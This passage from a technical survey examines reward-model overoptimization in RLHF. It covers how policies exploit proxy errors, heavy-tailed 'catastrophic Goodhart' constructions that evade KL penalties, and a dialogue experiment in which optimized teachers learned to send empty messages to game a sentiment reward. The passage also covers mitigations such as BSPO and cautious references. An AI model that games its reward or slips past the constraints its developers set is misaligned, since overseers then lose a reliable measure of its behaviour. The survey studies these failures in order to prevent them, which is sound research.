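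Best-of-n sampling makes the boundary between the two accounts less clear. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on responses from the initial policy, and best-of-n chooses among responses from the same policy, so every candidate comes from the reward model's training distribution. The gold reward still fell at large n. A response that appears once in 10,000 draws for a prompt is in-distribution in the sense that it came from the same policy, but the reward model's training data probably contained no response with the same mistake.

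### Low average error, large loss

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the extrapolation problem theoretically. It shows that when the distribution of responses shifts, a reward model with a small training error can still lead to a policy with large regret, meaning a gold reward far below the best achievable.

The earlier example with four responses has this property. The proxy overrates the fourth response by 15 points, but the reference model gives that response only once in 1,000 draws. The proxy's average error on the reference model's responses is therefore 0.015 points, and the proxy misorders about 0.2% of random pairs of them. A developer who checked the proxy on held-out comparisons would find it nearly perfect, yet the policy at β = 1 has a gold reward of −4.0, when 2 was possible.

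The coverage coefficient C gives a limit on the damage. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average overestimate under π ≤ √C · (root-mean-square error under μ)

where μ is the distribution of the reward model's training responses. In the example, the root-mean-square error is 0.47 points. At β = 1, C is about 720, which allows an average overestimate of up to 12.7 points. The actual gap between the proxy reward and the gold reward is also 12.7, because the whole error falls on the one response that the policy favors. So the limit can't be tightened in general.

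Real reward models may behave better than this worst case. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, even if one was larger and the other had more data. Their best-of-1,000 results weakly supported this. Best-of-1,000 has a C of about 500, so under the inequality, equally accurate reward models could still produce very different outcomes. If accuracy on familiar responses predicts robustness anyway, errors on familiar and rare responses probably have common causes, such as a network too small to judge quality well.

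### Agreement on supported and unsupported responses

Dai and colleagues tested the extrapolation explanation directly. They counted a response as unsupported if their estimated behavior policy gave any of its tokens a probability below 0.0001.

They collected every response a policy wrote during standard PPO training and paired each with a response from the initial model to the same prompt. They checked whether the proxy and gold models scored the same response higher in each pair. The main text reports one run, and the appendix adds two more with different random seeds.

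| Run | Agreement on supported responses | Agreement on unsupported responses | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (main text) | 75.91% | 58.10% | 17.81 |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% | 9.31 |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% | 15.80 |

The run in the main text had the widest gap, but the gap was large in all three runs. Agreement on supported responses was about as high as on the held-out test set, and the share of unsupported responses grew during training.

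The proxy also misranked about a quarter of the supported pairs, where guessing would misrank half. If quality and the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the two models would agree on exactly 75% of random pairs. So the proxy makes many errors even on familiar responses, as the selection account requires.

But selecting for ordinary noise can't explain the drop to about 60%. With that noise, a response chosen for a proxy score 4 points above average would really be better than a random response 95% of the time, so agreement would rise as training continued. Selecting for rare large errors could explain the drop. In the earlier example, a response with a proxy score of 8 is better than a random response only 52% of the time, even though the proxy scores it much higher.

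Unsupported responses also come later in training, when the policy has had more training steps in which to learn to exploit the proxy's mistakes. Dai and colleagues report average agreement over each run. They don't compare supported and unsupported responses from the same training step or with the same proxy score, so the gap may partly reflect how heavily the policy had been optimized.

Longer responses are also more likely to contain an unsupported token. If each token has a 0.5% chance of being unsupported, a 100-token response has a 39% chance of containing one, and a 400-token response has an 87% chance. Dai and colleagues found that plain PPO's responses grew until they were close to the maximum length, so longer responses probably explain some of the growth in unsupported responses. They also sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more common than they are under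 the policy's own probabilities.

The gold model may also be unreliable on these responses. Dai and colleagues trained it on 57,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback and used it to relabel the 30,000 comparisons for the proxies. A response unlike the proxy's training data is therefore likely to be unlike the gold model's too. If the gold model's choices were random, its agreement with the proxy would fall towards 50% however good the proxy was.

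### Forbidding unsupported tokens

Dai and colleagues' method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), gives unsupported tokens the worst possible value. PPO normally trains its value estimates towards the reward plus the expected value of what follows. BSPO changes the rule to

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ · E_π[Q(s′, a′)] if μ(a | s) > 0

Q(s, a) ← Q_min otherwise

where s is the text so far, a is the next token, μ is the estimated behavior policy and Q_min is lower than any value a response could really earn. This is the modified Bellman operator. In practice, the threshold of 0.0001 takes the place of zero, and the text right after an unsupported token gets a value of −15. PPO then learns to avoid that token.

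The low value also affects earlier tokens. Suppose a supported token leads to a reward of 2, but the policy follows it with an unsupported token 10% of the time. The supported token's value is then 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 15 = 0.3. It returns to 2 once the policy learns to avoid the unsupported token. A policy that uses only supported tokens therefore gets the same values as under ordinary PPO, however far it moves from the reference, whereas a KL penalty would apply to every change in probability.

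Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact values, the policy improves steadily until it earns the highest proxy reward possible using only supported tokens. So if the reward model overrates some familiar responses, the policy will learn to produce them.

The BSPO experiments used an 8-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The five baselines were PPO without a penalty, PPO with a KL penalty, the constrained PPO that limits the proxy score, and two methods that combine the scores of four reward models. With BSPO, the gold reward rose throughout training for all three proxies and ended higher than with any baseline, while most of the baselines overoptimized. Unsupported tokens stayed rare with BSPO but became much more common with the other methods as overoptimization began.

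Dai and colleagues also compared BSPO with KL penalties of several strengths. Under the KL penalties, the gold reward rose consistently only near the initial policy, but BSPO avoided overoptimization at larger KL divergences. This is better evidence for the extrapolation account than the agreement rates, because BSPO targets unsupported tokens and the gold reward stops falling. It also suggests that the KL penalty was discouraging harmless changes.

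The comparison favored BSPO in one respect, because the starting policy did not match the reward model's training data. BSPO's advantage might be smaller if the reference model had written the responses in that data. BSPO also doesn't completely replace the KL penalty. Dai and colleagues keep one in their pseudo-code and describe the two methods as compatible.

Thresholds from 0.0001 down to 0.000001 worked well. The policy improved more slowly at 0.001, perhaps because the rule excluded too many ordinary tokens, and at 0.0000001, perhaps because it allowed too many unusual ones. BSPO also kept its advantage when Dai and colleagues corrupted 15% of the proxy's training labels, although every method then reached a lower gold reward.

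To check the result without a gold reward model, they trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the original preference data and had GPT-4o judge the policies. The table shows how often each policy beat the starting model.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a penalty | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score of several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

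Unpenalized PPO ended slightly worse than the starting model. Reward model errors that are independent of quality can't explain a decline, but this one is small enough to be chance. BSPO kept improving. GPT-4o did not learn from the same comparisons as the proxy, so its judgments partly address the worry about the gold model. However, Dai and colleagues did not include PPO with a KL penalty in this test.

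### Length, apologies and other familiar features

The best evidence for the selection account comes from features that reward models learned from ordinary data. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT has questions with long answers and human preferences, Stack has technical questions with upvoted answers, and RLCD has conversations with automatically generated preferences.

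They sorted responses into groups by length, 20 tokens to a group, and measured how much the reward rose within each group. A rise within a group can't come from writing longer responses. The table shows what share of the total gain came from such rises, and compares ordinary PPO with PPO rewarded only for approaching a target length. Simulated judges built from language models compared both with the supervised model.

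| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, the policy raised its score almost entirely by writing more. A policy trained on the length reward, which ignores content, won about as often as one trained on the learned reward. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges themselves may prefer long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight responses from the supervised model gave even longer answers than training on the length reward did, but these won only 48% and 52% of comparisons.

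The reward models were biased toward longer responses before any policy exploited the bias. On the supervised model's own WebGPT responses, reward rose strongly with length. Within a batch of responses, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD, although the preference data favored longer answers only slightly. The answers in the WebGPT comparisons averaged 169 tokens, so a policy whose answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens was often writing at lengths covered by the reward model's training data. On RLCD, the training responses averaged 45 tokens, so the policy's 94-token responses were further outside the usual range, and extrapolation may have added to the bias.

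Singhal and colleagues tested a stronger KL penalty by raising β from 0.04 to 0.12. On WebGPT, the average length fell from 230 to 120 tokens and the total reward gain from 0.82 to 0.20, while the part of the gain not due to length only rose from 0.02 to 0.03. On the other two datasets, responses were about as long as before. In simulated comparisons, the policies trained with the stronger penalty beat ordinary PPO only 43% to 45% of the time. The stronger penalty mostly reduced the amount of optimization and did little to direct the policy towards qualities other than length.

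With the length reward, the KL penalty also raised the win rate on RLCD from 51% to 64%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out repetitive text, which would be an easy way to reach a target length. A penalty to the reference model can therefore make a crude reward less harmful without correcting its bias.

Apologies are another such feature. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned in training to score apologies highly, and a policy that exploited this. The exploiting responses had different hidden states, the numbers a network computes internally as it reads text, from normal responses to the same prompt. This difference doesn't show that such responses were missing from the reward model's training data, since apologies would resemble one another either way.

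### Accuracy as the policy moves

If extrapolation matters, a reward model should become less accurate as the policy drifts. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this even with unlimited data. A reward network usually can't represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the parameters that fit best on average over the initial policy's responses. Different parameters would fit a later policy's responses better. More comparisons from the initial policy would only give a more precise estimate of the original parameters.

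They first demonstrated the problem in a toy setting where each action is a point on a plane and the reward model is a tiny network. The network ranked pairs of actions from the initial policy well, but its accuracy on the policy's actions dropped quickly as training changed the policy. The true reward rose and then fell.

Their remedy reuses the old labels. After a stage of training, they retrain the reward model with each pair of responses a and b weighted by

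w = [π(a) · π(b)] / [π_ref(a) · π_ref(b)]

so that pairs the current policy is more likely to write count for more. In this setup the reference model wrote all the compared responses, which makes the weights computable. They also move the reference for the KL penalty to the current policy. With an 8-billion-parameter gold model as judge, the method beat ordinary training in all six settings. For a 1-billion-parameter summarizer, the win rate over reference summaries rose from 62.9% to 73.6%.

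Only part of this gain supports the view that overoptimization is caused by responses the reward model has not seen. In a separate test with one random seed, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the KL reference without changing the reward model raised that to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three.

The weighting was also very mild. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama raised each weight to the power 0.001 to limit extreme values, so a pair that was e^100 times less likely under the current policy still counted for about 90% as much. Stronger weighting gave no consistent improvement. They did not test a reward model retrained on the same data with equal weights, so some of the gain may come from replacing a reward model whose particular mistakes the policy had learned to exploit, which would favor the selection account.

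*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts the reward model to the policy's latest responses during PPO and reports faster training and a higher true reward, which fits the idea that drift makes reward models worse. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks how proxy and gold scores diverge for policies trained on rubrics, checklists of what a good answer should contain. On a medical task, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On a science task, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. These results show that a proxy other than a Bradley–Terry reward model can fail in the same way, but not whether the failure comes from unfamiliar answers or from familiar ones that the rubric overrates.

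A reward can also stay accurate throughout a run. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a reward that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. They could check the estimates against the true answers, so they didn't need a gold model. The gap between the estimated and true rates of correct answers stayed stable across 100 training steps and 25,600 sampled solutions. When they trained on only the problems that the starting model mostly failed, the reward became overconfident, estimating that 28% of answers were correct when the true rate was 17%.

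This was a short test by a company of its own reward model. The policy's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, so it may not have moved far enough to cause overoptimization. Still, the overconfidence on hard problems shows that a reward model can be wrong because of the prompts, which the KL penalty doesn't take into account.

### An experiment that would separate the accounts

The two accounts make different predictions about responses that are either unfamiliar or selected, but not both. Most experiments examine the output of an optimized policy, which is usually both. A better test would fix one reward model, trained on pairs written by the reference model, and collect four groups of responses to the same prompts.

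| | Drawn at random | Chosen for a high proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (only supported tokens) | Small errors on both accounts | Large errors only if selection matters |
| Unfamiliar (some unsupported tokens) | Large errors only if extrapolation matters | Large errors on both accounts |

One could get the familiar, selected responses from best-of-n sampling, removing unsupported responses before the selection. For the unfamiliar, unselected group, one could train a second reward model on separate comparisons, optimize a policy against it, and draw that policy's responses at random. This policy would have moved away from the reference without optimizing against the first reward model. Because two reward models often share a bias towards length, the two random groups should be matched to have about the same average length, and so should the two selected groups.

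People would then compare each response with a random one from the reference model. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the reward model's scores into a predicted win rate for each group. The error is the difference between this prediction and how often people prefer the group's responses. Using people avoids the need for a gold model, which may be just as inaccurate on unfamiliar text. About 150 comparisons per group would usually be enough to tell a 75% win rate from a 60% one, so the experiment would need roughly 600 human judgments.

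## Can a model stay close to its reference and still go badly wrong?

A policy can have a small KL divergence from its reference and still behave very differently, though developers use the penalty on the assumption that it won't. KL divergence is an average over responses, so it can stay small while the policy makes a few very rare responses millions of times likelier. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail this way if reward errors are large enough. The reference may also be a poor copy of the people whose behavior the developer trusts. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the penalty can fail because the reference is only a prediction of their behavior.

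### Rare responses with enormous scores

Kwa and colleagues split the proxy reward into the gold reward and an error. They then ask how often the reference model's responses have very large errors. Let F(t) be the probability that the error exceeds t. The error is heavy-tailed if, for every positive number a,

e^(a·t) · F(t) → ∞ as t → ∞

The error is heavy-tailed if F shrinks more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while the lognormal distribution and power laws such as F(t) = t⁻² have heavy ones.

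Their theorem covers any proxy reward that is heavy-tailed under the reference and has a finite mean. For any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence below ε. To construct one, pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, where c is the gain we want. Every response above the threshold becomes likelier by the same factor, and the rest become slightly less likely. The favored responses score at least t, so they add at least about (c/t) · t = c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about

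(c/t) · log(1/F(t))

For a normal distribution, log(1/F(t)) grows like t²/2, so the KL penalty rises as the threshold t increases. For a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the penalty falls towards zero while the gain stays at c or more.

Suppose an error exceeds t with probability F(t) = t⁻² for t above 1. Errors above a million occur once in 10¹² responses, and they average two million. Raising their probability to 10⁻⁵ adds about 20 points to the average reward, at a KL divergence of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ nats. If the error followed a standard normal distribution, the same divergence could add at most about 0.017 points, and adding 20 points would take 200 nats. The table repeats the construction with other thresholds and adds the coverage coefficient C.

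| Threshold | Probability before | Probability after | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 20 | 0.08 | 101 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 0.00015 | 101 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 20 | 0.0000002 | 101 |

By KL divergence, the last policy is almost identical to the reference. By coverage, all three are equally far from it.

The construction works for language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and because a model that chooses tokens one at a time can represent any distribution over whole responses.

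Such a small divergence can barely change the average gold reward if that reward is light-tailed. In the example, the average of a standard normal gold reward could rise or fall by at most 0.017 points. Kwa and colleagues call the outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", meaning that the proxy reward is enormous and the policy is no better than the model it started from. The policy need not be noticeably worse on average, either. The danger is in the rare extreme responses. A policy that gives one once in 100,000 times will do so about ten times in a million conversations, and a developer who reads a few hundred samples will probably see nothing unusual.

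### Light-tailed errors and independence

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the gold reward of the best penalized policy grows without limit as β falls, provided that the gold reward has no upper limit and that the gold reward and the error are light-tailed and independent of each other.

The formula for the optimal policy shows why. It multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), and when r is the sum of a gold reward and an error, this factor is the product of a factor for each. If the two are independent, the policy's gold rewards have the same distribution as if the developer had optimized the gold reward directly with the same β. If both also follow standard normal distributions and β is 0.5, the proxy reward rises by 4 points and the gold reward by 2, exactly as it would with a perfect reward model. The error doubles the KL divergence from 2 nats to 4 but does not reduce the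 gold reward.

The contrast between heavy and light tails doesn't depend on KL. Kwa and colleagues analyzed a policy that keeps every response scoring above a threshold, assuming the errors are independent of the gold reward. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the gold reward's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average gold reward of the kept responses returns to the reference's level as the threshold rises. If the errors' tails shrink faster than any exponential, that average grows without limit. They checked this by simulating best-of-n with n up to 65,536. With normal errors, the gold reward rose throughout. With errors that were lognormal or followed a Student's t-distribution, which has power-law tails, the gold reward peaked at an n of around 100 to 1,000 and then declined in five of six cases.

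El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, independently reached a similar conclusion by studying the correlation between the proxy and the goal among the top-scoring options. This correlation becomes negative if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. They estimate that even when the overall correlation is 0.99, selecting a smaller fraction than about the top 14% of options can do harm. Selecting the top 14% corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 2 nats.

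Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think it fails for real reward models. They give an example in which errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of gold reward, yet optimization still fails. Gold rewards follow a standard normal distribution. Responses within one standard deviation of the mean get scores with an error of standard deviation 2, and all other responses get a score equal to their gold reward. A score of 10 can then come from a five-standard-deviation error or from a gold reward ten standard deviations above the mean, and the error is far more common. So almost all the top-scoring responses have ordinary gold rewards. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of the average gold reward at 0, but it works out to 1, because responses at the upper end of the noisy range need a smaller error to reach the same score. Either way, the gold reward stops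 improving.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, worked out two cases in which goal and error depend on each other. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal. If the goal varies more than the error, it keeps rising with the proxy, whatever the correlation between them. In the other, the error follows a power law and the worst options tend to have the largest errors, so optimizing the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a still worse case, in which the goal falls without limit even though the error's mean and variance are the same at every level of the goal and only the thickness of its tail changes.

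Gao and colleagues had concluded that independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall in gold reward they observed. The reward models Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, so they favor the explanation that error and quality are dependent. They suggest that a policy optimized for high error may activate features of the reward model that are bad for quality.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

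Strictly, no reward model has a heavy tail, because only finitely many texts fit in its limited context. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. They measured the reward because they could not observe the error, and they argue that a light-tailed reward is strong evidence of light-tailed errors.

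A 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant reward model and Starling 7B-alpha, also a reward model, each scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 short responses from Llama 2 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant model's scores on random text looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on the Llama responses. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Llama responses are better evidence because no developer uses random text as a reference.

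However, a sample of 16,000 responses gives almost no information about events rarer than one in 16,000, and a policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats can consist entirely of responses from a set that the reference samples about once in 22,000 draws. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method attackers use to find text that defeats a model's safeguards. The highest-scoring sequence scored about 2.24, compared with about −0.33 for ordinary Llama responses, and its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.7.

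They then imagined a policy that produces this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise matches Llama. Its KL divergence is

0.01 · (log 0.01 + 1,339.7) ≈ 13.35 nats

for a gain in average reward of only 0.01 · (2.24 + 0.33) ≈ 0.026. At the same KL divergence, a policy could consist entirely of the top-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's responses, which would raise the reward much more. So this sequence is nowhere near good enough to exploit. But the search looked only for high scores, and a catastrophic policy needs text that scores highly without being astronomically unlikely. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might find heavier tails.

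Later measurements also point to light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer open reward model, on mathematics responses from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In nine further cases sampled to check an earlier finding, a normal curve fitted the top 20% of scores well, although the rest of each distribution was skewed or had several peaks. But the top 20% of scores are far less extreme than the top one in a million. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) also emphasizes that tails may differ between prompts, so a test that pools prompts could miss a few with heavy tails.

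In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared penalties on rewards they had deliberately made heavy-tailed. They replaced the KL divergence with Rényi divergences, which give more weight to large probability ratios. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of C, so it would be 4.6 for every policy in the table above. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting such a divergence also limits the average reward for tails such as exp(−√t), which are heavier than exponential but lighter than any power law. In their experiments, Rényi penalties of higher order inflated the reward tail less than KL did and kept the proxy closer to the gold reward.

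### Would training find these policies?

The theorem shows that bad policies with a tiny KL divergence exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that these are only one family of high-scoring policies. With an unbounded heavy-tailed reward, the penalized objective has no maximum, so the result depends on how training proceeds. They think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence, in which case the gold reward may also increase.

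They still expect problems in some common setups. If a developer holds the KL divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did, the policy can raise its score by making its rare extreme responses more extreme. Once the average score is large, improving ordinary responses adds very little to it. Another risky setup passes the *average* reward through a function with an upper limit. Once the average is high enough, the policy gains nothing from more reward and does best by returning almost all the way to the reference while still giving an occasional extreme response. Limiting the score of each *individual* response prevents the problem, because no response can then score high enough to matter at a tiny probability. If the true reward is heavy-tailed, as with trading profits, such a limit would introduce its own error.

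Readers of an earlier forum version, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, objected that reinforcement learning makes a response more likely only after sampling it or something similar. The extreme responses would therefore have to appear during training, where a developer could spot their scores as outliers. One of the writers agreed and changed a claim that detection could be "impossible" to "difficult". The objection is supported by the fact that a response with a probability of 10⁻¹² under the reference has about a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a million samples from it.

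The objection is weaker if the policy can approach the extreme in small steps, each of which raises the reward a little. Kwa and colleagues built such a case by training the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO. They treated a reward model's score as the gold reward and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. An automatic controller adjusted β towards a KL target of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat more than usual. Later its responses were full of the word, and the proxy reward exceeded 10⁹.

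This run shows that a KL controller can fail to control the divergence under a heavy-tailed reward, but it is weak evidence that a policy can go wrong while staying close to its reference. Kwa and colleagues do not report the KL divergence the policy reached, but text full of "the" is probably far more than 0.5 nats from normal writing. A controller that raises β by at most 2% a step, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used, would need more than 1,000 steps to raise it a billionfold.

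The forum version also proposes a different limit, which caps how many times likelier any response can become than it was under the reference. If the cap is 1,000 and the probability of an error above t is t⁻², the highest average error a policy can reach is about 63, by choosing only the 0.1% of responses with the largest errors. A KL limit, however tight, does not bound the average error for this distribution.

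### A reference that cannot rule things out

Bounding the reward removes the problem Kwa and colleagues describe, but not the one Cohen and colleagues describe, which concerns the reference and arises even with rewards between 0 and 1. Developers want a policy that stays close to a trusted policy, such as the behavior of careful people, but they can only penalize its distance from a model trained to imitate those people.

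Imitation training makes KL(trusted ‖ reference) small, and the penalty makes KL(policy ‖ reference) small, but together they don't limit KL(policy ‖ trusted). Suppose the trusted behavior never includes some action, and the reference takes that action once in 1,000 times but otherwise matches the trusted behavior. Then KL(trusted ‖ reference) is only about 0.001 nats. A policy identical to the reference has zero penalty, yet its KL divergence from the trusted behavior is infinite.

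A better predictor might not solve this. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal predictor, which considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the trusted person's actions. It gives each n-bit program a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each action. Their proof that such a reference is easy to exploit goes as follows.

1. Take any program that predicts the trusted person well. Build a second program that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on acts to earn nearly the maximum reward.
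2. The second program is longer by Δ bits, which cover descriptions of the event and the reward, a number that sets how much reward to aim for, and the code for the switch.
3. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
4. Until the event happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative weights.
5. When the event does happen, at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the predictor's total weight is on programs that now seek reward.

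A policy that switches to seeking reward at that moment therefore has a KL divergence from the reference of at most about 0.69Δ nats, however long it continues. It can imitate the reference until then, which leaves its whole KL allowance for the switch. The argument doesn't depend on the trusted person's actual character. The person might never behave this way, but the predictor can't rule it out in a situation where it has no examples of the person acting.

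More data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but it helps very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

How much the bound matters depends on Δ. Cohen and colleagues describe its fixed part as small, since it covers only a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. But if the whole switch took 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of code, the bound would be 693 nats. A chatbot held to 10 nats over a short reply would stay far below that, but an agent allowed 0.42 nats a token, the average in Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment experiment, could reach it in about 1,650 tokens.

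Rudner and colleagues found the opposite problem in references fitted for robots, which were far too certain in unfamiliar states and made the penalty explode. A well-calibrated predictor is uncertain in those states, which weakens the penalty. Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL to total variation distance, another common measure of difference between distributions. Under a limit on total variation distance, only actions that maximize the reward become more likely, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted policy.

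### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested whether ordinary language models share the weakness by setting up conversations between a teacher and a student. They trained a policy to write the teacher's lines. The Mixtral-8x7B base model, which has had no fine-tuning on human preferences, wrote the student's lines and served as the policy's reference. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

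A fixed β did not work, because either the reward outweighed the penalty once the policy found a good strategy, or the penalty was so strong that the policy never improved. The researchers therefore built the limit into the network. At each token the policy set how much of its remaining KL allowance to use, and the network mixed the policy's preferences with the reference's probabilities to match that amount. Three runs had an allowance of 10 nats for the whole episode, and three had 20. A fourth 10-nat run was excluded because it had learned too little.

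The teachers learned to send empty messages. The students then replied with empty messages too, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Because empty turns are short, an episode could hold many of them. With a KL divergence of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit in more turns.

Most of the KL divergence arose in the first few messages. After a few empty messages, the base model gives another one a high probability, so continuing adds very little KL divergence. Suppose, for illustration, that the base model gives an empty message a probability of 0.001 on the first turn, 0.05 on the second, 0.4 on the third and 0.98 on each of the next 30. A teacher that sends only empty messages then has a KL divergence of about 11.4 nats, of which the first three turns account for 10.8.

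GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the less optimized teacher.

| Comparison | Chosen as better | Chosen as more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model over 10-nat policy | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model over 20-nat policy | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat policy over 20-nat policy | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues also retrained the policies on 512-token episodes with the same limits on total KL divergence, which halved the divergence per token. Empty messages were about as frequent as before under the 10-nat limit and more frequent under the 20-nat limit. The researchers conclude that developers should consider the total KL divergence of a conversation rather than the divergence per token.

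Ten nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that the teacher keeps answering with silence in even that share of real conversations of this kind, so they infer that the policy is further from real human behavior than from the base model. They are guessing about the training data, which may include many badly formatted transcripts with blank turns. If it does, the base model predicted its data correctly, and the mistake is treating all of that data as trusted behavior. The experiment also doesn't show whether a supervised fine-tuned reference would be as easy to lead into silence.

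Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment differs from the setting of their theorem. The theorem concerns a policy that finds a near-optimal strategy after an unprecedented event, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian predictor. Silence is simple, but not because it earns a high reward. The experiment does support the central step of the argument, that a policy can use a small KL allowance to push a predictive model into simple behavior that the model would rarely start by itself but readily continues once started.

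### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference, based on earlier work by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. It keeps a set of the most plausible explanations of the trusted person's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person what to do.

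Suppose three explanations remain, equally plausible, and they assign these probabilities to three actions.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Explanation 2 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Explanation 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Ordinary Bayesian average | 0.70 | 0.297 | 0.003 |
| Cautious reference | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |

The cautious reference asks for help 20% of the time. A policy that always takes action C has a KL divergence of 5.7 nats from the ordinary average, which a generous limit would allow, but an infinite divergence from the cautious reference.

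If the set contains the true explanation, the cautious reference never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted person does. A policy's KL divergence from the cautious reference is then at least as large as its divergence from the trusted person, so limiting the first also limits the second. The set keeps the true explanation with high probability if the developer makes the set large enough. The system also asks for help less often over time.

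Nobody can yet build this reference for a language model. The ideal version has to consider every program, and Cohen and colleagues say how to approximate it is an open question. An ensemble of models might replace the full set of explanations, but they hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because it might leave out the explanation that matters. The method could also prevent a model from far surpassing the people it imitates. Nor would it fix heavy-tailed reward errors. If trusted people occasionally write a response that the reward overrates, the cautious reference may give that response some probability too, and a policy could still make it millions of times more likely while barely increasing the KL divergence.

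## Do DPO and similar methods keep a model near its training data?

Reverse KL is an average over the policy's own responses, so a developer has to sample from the policy to measure it. Direct preference methods train on recorded comparisons and usually don't sample from the policy. DPO's loss compares the policy with the reference model only on the recorded responses. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the common view that the KL constraint is nonetheless "implicitly integrated" into DPO, because the reference model appears in its loss.

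### From the optimal policy to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, wanted to avoid training a separate reward model and running reinforcement learning against it. They took the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

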